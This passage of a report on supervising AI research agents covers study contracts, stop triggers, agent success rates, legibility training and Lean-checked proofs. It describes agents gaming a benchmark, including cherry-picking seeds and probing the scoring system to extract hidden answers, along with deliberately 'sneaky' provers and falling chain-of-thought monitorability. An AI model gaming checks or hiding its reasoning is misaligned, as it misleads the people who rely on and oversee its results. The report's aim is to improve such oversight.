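This is a large difference, but the conditions were not equal. The two people were tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set partly served as a validation set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and checked two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

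#### How much direction helped

The agents did substantially better when the researchers gave each of them a different direction to explore. Nine agents with separate directions improved faster and finished with a higher score than nine without. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The assigned directions were deliberately vague, so they required little human planning.

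Agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. During development, the team tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made plans, wrote code, ran a quick test, trained fully and analysed the results. Agents did better with no workflow. Those on the fixed path rushed into full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption, while those without one tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment. Giving agents a large pool of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, also led to much worse results. These lessons come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues did not validate them at full scale.

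The findings fit a study contract that fixes the question, the data and the metric but lets the agent choose the order of work. They are less favourable to having a person approve every step. However, the team did not test a study contract, so its results do not show that one would leave performance unharmed.

#### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On the coding data, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which were correct. They also grouped the programs by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups had more correct programs.

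Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring system. They submitted their predictions, changed the answer to one test example and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours. With a more practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

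A study contract would catch some of this. It could require a list of every seed, which the checker could compare with the report. But a sponsor cannot forbid a shortcut that she hasn't thought of, and using the most common answer might not break any rule she had written. Some of the shortcuts even worked on separate test data that the researchers had made harder or drawn from other sources. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. A sponsor can keep such a dataset from the agent and name it in the contract as the final test.

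#### The attempt at production scale

The team also tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best version gained 0.5 points, within the range of random variation. The idea relied on the untrained model's own preference between two replies, but that signal was too weak on the production data to be useful.

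Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple method. A single attempt with one idea gives a sponsor good reason to limit the permitted claims to the models and data that the agent used, though it does not show that the agents' methods fail in large models generally. Anyone who decides to apply a finding at a larger scale needs a new test at that scale.

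### When to check in and what should stop a run

When an agent works for several days, its sponsor can check on it many times, but most of those checks are of little use. They are most useful just before the agent spends a lot of money or makes a choice that will be hard to reverse. In the duplicate-pages study, the sponsor might check once between the trial run and the training of all ten models, and again before the agent opens the test split.

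*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) builds such moments into a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine-learning theory. After the literature review, the system checks whether the project looks feasible. After the experiments and proofs, it decides whether to proceed, do more work or rethink the direction. It saves its state after each stage, so a person can stop a run and resume it later without paying to repeat the completed stages.

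Earlier versions often kept working long after the main results were in place, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse through too much editing or drift from the topic. The current version limits the number of repetitions, and the developers encourage it to stop and ask for guidance when more work seems likely to add little. Abdelmoneum and colleagues do not consider the problem of when to stop fully solved, since an agent can keep producing text indefinitely and has to judge for itself whether the text adds anything.

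A sponsor should therefore not leave every stop to the agent's judgment. Past failures suggest some triggers that software can watch for:

- the agent opens the test split early, or reads files outside the approved scope;
- more runs fail than the contract allows;
- the agent sends the scoring system a series of answers that differ in only one place;
- the score jumps far above anything that people or earlier agents have achieved;
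- spending reaches the agreed limit.

Access to forbidden files should stop the run at once, because the damage may be irreversible. A surprisingly high score may be genuine, so pausing the agent while somebody reads the logs is enough. Under this rule, Anthropic's researchers would have paused their agents well before the score reached 0.97.

Asking the agent what it is doing is a weaker check. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent's answers may not reflect how it actually reached a decision. It also notes that agents can run for days or weeks, which may produce more than a scientist has time to review. Both are reasons to keep logs outside the agent's control and let software search them. Anthropic's team stored its important logs outside the sandboxes so that the agents couldn't delete them by accident.

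Some decisions have no clear trigger. An early result may suggest that the hypothesis is wrong, that the experiment is flawed, or that a different question has become more interesting. In *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), the AI research institute Ai2 says that steering a project through such changes is harder than automating the individual tasks. The benchmark *SciΠvot* (2026) tests AI models on 248 such decisions from research projects, each with two options and a reference answer. A model that did well on it might still be a poor supervisor, because in a real project it would also have to notice when a decision was needed.

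### How many interventions are enough

Abdelmoneum and colleagues aimed to get from a strong hypothesis to a serious academic paper with at most ten "steers". A steer is a deliberate human intervention that changes the direction, limits or scope of a run. The system's own decisions to repeat a stage do not count. In the developers' experience, doing this with ordinary AI tools often takes around a thousand prompts.

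Ten is a design goal, and no evaluation shows that it is enough. The developers say a convincing test would need repeated runs on several kinds of task, a log of every human intervention, and expert assessments of the papers.

A count of interventions is also a poor measure of supervision. Replacing the research question would count the same as asking for one more graph. A person who has used nine of her ten allowed interventions might hesitate to use the last one on a doubtful result. Reducing routine corrections makes sense, but an emergency stop should never count towards a limit.

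The timing of human interventions may matter more than their number. Abdelmoneum and colleagues cite the developers of Agent Laboratory, who found that human feedback between the stages of a project improved its quality. Scientists also follow up selectively when they use chatbots. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who work for OpenAI as staff or contractors, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests on average, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. Because they saw each answer as it arrived, the study does not show how often people should interrupt an agent that works alone.

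### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how often a person will have to step in. The company estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

The rate varies widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar gives averages for broader categories of work from August to October, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

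The 79% is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to help monitor other agents, but about one monitoring task in five still needed a person or failed. The average also does not show whether the agents missed minor slowdowns or serious faults, and that difference matters more for oversight than the rate.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI figure that sounds similar but measures something else. Over the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That is a share of the successes, while the November figures are shares of all tasks. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, complete 35 alone, complete 40 with help and fail at 25. The unaided rate is 35%, and 53% of the successes needed help.

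OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model, but the figures would understate the models' improvement if researchers started giving agents harder tasks.

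The same article reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. At a success rate of 46%, a researcher with four agents on separate tasks should expect about two to need her help. With sixteen agents on three-hour tasks, she would face nearly nine problems every three hours, or about one every 20 minutes, which leaves very little time to study a result in depth. This assumes that she notices every problem, but an agent may hand in flawed work as finished.

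A sponsor can reduce the load by giving agents the types of task they usually complete and running fewer agents on the rest. But these figures mostly concern well-defined work, and success is much harder to judge in open-ended research. In the open-ended case studies mentioned earlier, the original experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

### What scientists want to keep under human control

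The people who would have to supervise agents disagree about what limits to set on them. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) draws on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences, whom the institute found through a network from its earlier surveys. The interviews were exploratory, and EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) notes that they do not represent scientific opinion as a whole.

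Many of the scientists were glad to hand over repetitive work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures, but they wanted to be able to check it. Several already compared AI answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and tools that find only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Scientists might also need to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and what information it had opened.

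Ai2 groups these concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The sponsor can address some of them directly in a contract by requiring a list of rejected sources and naming the files the agent may read. Privacy in particular needs a decision before the run, because if an agent sends medical study participants' records to an outside service, rejecting the paper at a later review won't make the records private again.

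The scientists disagreed more about ideas and writing. According to EconoTimes, one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's unpublished work, which raises questions of confidentiality and fairness. One political scientist feared that restrictions on what AI systems may discuss could hinder research on political violence or human rights abuses.

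Several also worried about losing skills. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limited their AI use while learning techniques they hoped to teach future students. An experienced scientist may lose nothing by handing over a familiar procedure, but a trainee may need to do it by hand several times before they can tell when an agent has done it badly.

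## Training models to give checkable answers, and the accuracy it costs

At the end of a run, the sponsor needs a result that she can follow and check for mistakes. A developer can train a model to write its results that way. But a company that insists on legible results may get less accurate ones, need more time and computing to produce them, and have to give up some methods.

### Three kinds of cost

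The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to give checkable answers. It doesn't include extra writing and computing, which a company can provide without losing accuracy. For example, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a monitorability tax.

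The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, measures the performance a model loses through alignment by the extra computing needed to regain it. If the developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, this alignment tax is 100%. He argues that even a 10% tax could lose a company many customers in a competitive market. Alignment research could bear a much higher tax. If it uses 1% of the budget for a new AI system, a tax of 1,000% raises its cost to only 11% of the original budget. He worries more about delay, because alignment research is of little use if it falls behind the systems it is meant to make safe.

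A strict demand for legibility can also rule out a method that works because nobody can explain why it does. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, point out that people recognise faces easily but struggle to explain why a face belongs to a particular person. They also imagine an AI system that writes code that runs very fast but that programmers cannot follow.

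A company can often avoid this last drawback by asking for evidence that a method works instead of an explanation of why. It can test a prediction method on data the agent has never seen, and for some programs a formal proof can replace a readable explanation. The drawback remains where there is no good test and the explanation is the only evidence.

### The prover-verifier game

The term "legibility tax" comes from the paper by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted a model's solutions to be easy for people to check, but collecting human judgments throughout training is slow. So they trained with a much smaller model in place of human checkers, and tested afterwards whether people benefited too.

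Their method adapts a game that other researchers proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a small one, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The prover is instructed to convince the verifier either with correct solutions, as the "helpful" prover, or with wrong ones, as the "sneaky" prover.

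In theory, the game should produce a prover and a verifier with two properties. Let x be a problem, z a solution, and v(x, z) the verifier's verdict, which is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it.

- **Completeness:** for every x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every x and every prover from the same family of models, if z is wrong, then v(x, z) = 0.

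A useful verifier must both accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones (soundness), because it could do one perfectly and fail at the other by accepting or rejecting everything. Since no real model or person is perfect, Kirchner and colleagues settled for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool and accepts most of the prover's correct solutions. Even perfect soundness would cover only provers from the same family, so it would not guarantee that the verifier could resist a more capable model released a year later.

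#### The rewards

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. Its training maximises

log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong))

where V is the verifier's score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value rises as the verifier puts the correct solution further ahead of the wrong one. (A small additional term keeps the scores centred on zero.)

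The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. Its reward depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of the batch.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −V′ | V′ |
| Correct or wrong, with an average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution that the verifier finds slightly less convincing than average, but only 0.3 for a wrong solution with a V′ of 0.3. The reward therefore sometimes favours a convincing wrong solution over a less convincing correct one, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

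Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it worked best in training. They also tried one that put correctness first, but with it the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could recognise a sneaky solution by its style without checking the mathematics.

#### The training rounds

In each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then reset the prover to its original state and train it against this verifier. Only the solutions carry over between rounds, and training on them exposes each new verifier to the tricks that fooled the previous ones.

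The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler as a result. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied by five both times and got 75. Every line looked orderly, and a reader had to reread the question to find the error.

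The size of the verifier mattered too. When it was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped improving between rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a checker can be too weak for the job. If so, the method may get harder to use as the gap in ability between research agents and the people who check them widens.

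### The lost accuracy and the human test

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

According to OpenAI, the version trained to give checkable answers gained only half as much accuracy over the starting model as the version trained for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracy at 60% and 80% respectively, a difference, or legibility tax, of 20 percentage points.

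The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. Each judge saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and received no feedback. The judges made 15,983 judgments. The researchers removed four judges who did no better than chance. They also removed the problems for which a prover had produced only correct or only wrong solutions, which were about a third of the total.

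Judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained for correctness as on solutions from a less heavily trained one, and they also needed more time. The difference was greatest on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

With the checkable prover, judges became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they could check its solutions as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. So the model's accuracy rose during training, while its solutions ended up no harder or easier to check than they had been at the start.

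The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot, ten people who had a minute for each solution found the sneaky prover's later work harder to judge. But Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or tiredness could have affected the results, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month.

The time limit also matters to the main test because, given ten minutes, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and ignore the model's explanation. A sponsor with five hours to check several days of an agent's work is more like the hurried judges, since she can't redo the work either.

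The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain because the researchers could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but still readable. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to give checkable answers, because the prover had to solve the problem and make its solution easy to check in the same text. People usually do rough work first when they solve a hard problem, then write a clean version. The researchers suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its work into a readable solution.

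Kim and Lee built such a system with two models. They first trained the solver solely to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. The second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. The translator is "faithful" when the rewritten solution gives the same final answer as the original.

The translator learns through a game much like the original one. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and has to make a wrong answer convincing. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the rounds repeat. Because the solver is not trained to convince the verifier, its accuracy should not suffer.

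Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Rerun of the ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This follows largely from the design, since the translator kept the solver's final answer in 99.8% of cases and so could hardly make it less accurate. It is harder to establish that the rewriting helps a reader. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better organised and that the verifier became harder to fool, but they ran no test with people.

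The 22.3% figure is not a good estimate of the tax either. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm from the OpenAI team, and they stopped the ordinary game in its fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The prover in their rerun also had no separate space to reason before writing its solution, which they accept could be another main cause of the low score.

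#### A shorter solution with a missing step

One of the paper's examples shows how a tidy rewrite can go wrong by leaving out a step. The problem is to find the total number of books borrowed from a library if people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. Before training, the translator repeated this at tedious length. After eight rounds of training, it gave 42 and 126, then stated the answer, 168, without showing the addition.

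The sneaky translator's version from the same round also included the 42 and the 126, but gave 126 as the answer. The two solutions differ only in the final number. A reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition herself. That is easy here, but in a long argument the missing step could be the one she most needs to see.

#### An explanation that may not be how the answer was found

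The faithfulness test compares final answers, so the translator can pass while giving different reasons from the solver's. This need not matter in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately define legibility as the ability to check a solution, regardless of the reasoning that led the model to it.

An experiment is different because the account of what happened is part of the evidence. In the duplicate-pages study, the agent picked the best of forty settings and reported that setting's score, 71.4% correct, on the same questions it had used to choose it. A translator could turn this into a clear paper about a single setting that ends with the same 71.4%, and the translation would be faithful by Kim and Lee's definition. The sponsor could understand every sentence without learning that the score was inflated. Somebody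 would have to compare the translation with the run record before relying on it.

The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which raises a related problem. The training reward penalises a convincing translation of a wrong answer, but it penalises one with a below-average score more heavily, so training does little to encourage translations that make the mistake obvious. A sponsor would want a translation that makes a bad result look as doubtful as it is.

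### When the lost accuracy is worth it

Legibility is worth the lost accuracy if it lets a checker stop enough harmful errors. Suppose a company can get 100 results from either of two models. In this illustrative example, the accuracies are the 80% and 60% that Kim and Lee cite, and the other numbers are invented.

Suppose the checker catches 40% of the wrong results from the model trained for correctness and 80% of those from the legible model. Assume for now that the checker accepts every correct result.

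| Model | Correct results | Wrong results | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness | 80 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Trained for legibility | 60 | 40 | 32 | 8 |

By choosing the legible model, the company loses 20 correct results and avoids four accepted errors. Let H be the harm from one accepted error, measured against the value of one correct result. The two models are equally good when

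80 − 12H = 60 − 8H

which gives H = 5. The legible model is the better choice only if an accepted error does more than five times as much harm as a correct result does good.

H depends on how the company will use the result. H could be far above 5 if a false finding about duplicate pages would spoil the data for an expensive new model. It may be less than 1 if the finding is a rough idea that a colleague will test again next week, and in that case the company should choose the more accurate model.

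The checker also has to catch at least 70% of the legible model's errors. At that rate, it would accept 12 of the 40 errors, as many as with the other model. At any lower rate, the company would get fewer correct results and accept more errors, so no value of H could justify choosing the legible model.

A smaller loss of accuracy changes the result considerably. If the legible model gets 75 results right and the checker still catches 80% of its errors, the company loses five correct results and avoids seven accepted errors. The break-even point falls to 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.7. If a translator preserved all 80 correct results and raised the catch rate to 80%, the company would gain whenever errors did any harm, ignoring the cost of the extra computing. Kim and Lee's results make it plausible that a translator could preserve the correct results, but leave its effect on the catch rate untested.

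Checkers also reject correct results they cannot follow. If the checker rejected 15% of the less legible model's correct results, the company could use only 68 of them. The break-even point in the original example would fall from 5 to 2, because (68 − 60) ÷ (12 − 8) = 2.

On a task whose outcome can be graded, the more accurate model can be the better choice. If software catches 95% of errors from both models, it lets through one error from the accurate model and two from the legible one. A company that chose the legible model would give up accuracy and get nothing in return. None of these figures include the reviewers' time, which could also differ between the models.

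### From school problems to research papers

The prover-verifier experiments needed known correct answers, which software compared with the model's final answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. Open-ended research is that kind of work. A developer could train a model on tasks with known answers and hope that it also wrote checkable solutions to other tasks, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset and did not test this. Planting errors in finished studies would also supply labels, though a model might learn to avoid only the planted kinds of error.

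Later studies still use exam questions, but harder ones, and mostly examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models on graduate-level science questions. Except for the Claude models, every reasoning model sometimes drifted into unreadable text, more so on harder questions. The models then returned to normal prose for the answer, so someone reading only the answer would not have noticed the problem.

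Jose's results are mixed on whether readable reasoning reduces accuracy. When he cut off the reasoning of one model, QwQ, where it became unreadable and made the model answer, it gave 36% more wrong answers. But the cut also removed any useful reasoning that came later. When he compared 100 attempts at each question, the attempts with readable reasoning were right about as often as the others, with an average correlation of only 0.061. He concludes that training for readable reasoning need not reduce accuracy much.

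Some of the unreadable text may have little to do with how hard the questions are. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that rerunning Jose's test of the model DeepSeek-R1 through a different hosting company gave an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. Training choices also matter. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found that several ways of training models on mathematics produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical reasoning, especially when the settings made the models' word choices more random.

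*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The researchers showed small models progressively longer parts of each piece and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Reasoning from the more accurate of the 12 models tended to help the small models less (correlation −0.39).

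That tendency has clear exceptions. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helping small models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The study also compares different models as their developers released them, so it does not measure what any one model would lose through legibility training. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure helped predict whether small models could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but predicted less well when the reasoning relied on facts. Most experimental papers rely on many facts about what the researchers did.

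The scoring instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) count reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even if it is confused or incorrect. A model could therefore score highly for legibility while its readers missed most of its mistakes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define it differently, so a sponsor cannot directly compare their figures. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

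The mathematics results apply best to the parts of a paper that resemble mathematics problems, such as a derivation, a statistical calculation or a short piece of code. These parts can contain everything needed to check them, and training a model to show each step could help a sponsor find a wrong one. The results are much less useful for claims about what happened in an experiment. If an agent writes that its scores came from the test split, a sponsor can't tell from the text alone whether they actually came from the validation split, however clear the writing is.

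## Using run records and machine-checked proofs when the argument is hard to read

A sponsor can find out which split the scores came from by reading the evaluation script or running it herself, without having to follow the agent's reasoning. These checks matter most when a result is too long or too badly written for anyone to read through, but each covers only part of what she needs to know.

| Check | What it can establish | What a person must still judge |
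|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The reported numbers come from this code and this data | Whether the code measures what the paper claims |
| Testing on held-out data | The result also holds on data the agent never used | Whether the data are really new and resemble the intended use |
| A physical experiment | The predicted effect occurs outside the computer | Whether the instruments measured the right thing |
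| A formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what the paper claims |

If the sponsor reruns the duplicate-pages study with the same seeds, she should get 71.4% again, apart from small differences between machines. A match would rule out an invented number. But the script will also read the validation split a second time, so the rerun will repeat the mistake.

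A fresh set of medical questions could expose the mistake even if she never opened the script, but she would need a lot of them. The reported gain is 2.5 percentage points, from 68.9% to 71.4%. If two models each answer n new questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about

√(0.689 × 0.311 ÷ n + 0.714 × 0.286 ÷ n)

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is 2.0 points, so a gain of 2.5 points could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions, it falls to 0.65 points. This calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The error is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions.

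Physical experiments can mislead too. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds. But Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny of how it identified the compounds showed how much its success depended on reliable measurement.

When a check is automatic and reliable, developers can build it into the search. In FunSearch, a language model proposed programs and an automatic evaluator ran each one, so nobody had to rely on the model's assessment of its own programs. The process produced advances in mathematics.

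### How a machine-checked proof works

Mathematicians normally accept a proof after experts have read it and found no gap. In a formal proof, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The best-known of these languages is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions) and earlier steps. The check works the same way however long the proof is.

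People can still misread a successful check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published in November 2026 about any proof "verified in Lean". The questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

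Only a person can judge whether the statement in the Lean file matches the intended claim. Suppose an agent sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but writes "some even number" in the file. Lean will then accept a one-line proof, because 4 = 2 + 2.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug to make Lean mark a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Mathematicians therefore also run important proofs through separately written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

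Even if all four answers are satisfactory, the written paper can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is as wrong as before.

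This matters to a colleague who borrows a step from the paper, though it is harmless to someone who needs only the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating faithfully from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their argument rules out a perfect automatic translator, but an expert can still compare one paper with one Lean file.

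### The Riemann results

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a partial result that Anthropic reported in August 2026. A staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, which falls short of the full hypothesis but improves on the previous best of about 42%.

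Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote roughly 31 million tokens (about 23 million words). Human mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and reviewers examined specific gaps. The proof was formalized in Lean only after that. An independent proof by a different method later reached the same bounds. Mathematicians therefore had an argument they could read as well as a machine check.

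On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code first, without a conventional paper.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's questions one by one. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

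Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors in Lean 4.33.1. This was one of the versions with the bug that Trail of Bits had found, so compilation without the extra checkers would have been weaker evidence. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran the full proof through nanoda, a checker written in another programming language, which accepted it in under 28 minutes. He used Claude Code to run his checks, but anyone can repeat them without it.

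Official recognition will take much longer. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

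### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity in the solution becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another AI model took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

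Human review was much slower. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that independent review of the 166-page paper was still incomplete in late September. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR that month believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans."

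The Lean check left two matters for people to settle. One was whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The Clay Institute's problem has several versions, and many mathematicians care most about the one without an outside force. OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize only through what Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls "a controversial loophole". A formal statement can accurately describe the less interesting version of the problem.

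The other was whether the Lean code confirms the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found several places where it does not. One estimate in the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives (its rates of change) using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker and doesn't establish the paper's estimate. In another place, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

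They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. De Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that outsiders have run the Lean proof through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed. The evidence for the theorem is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 166 pages, which mathematicians were still trying to follow at the end of October.

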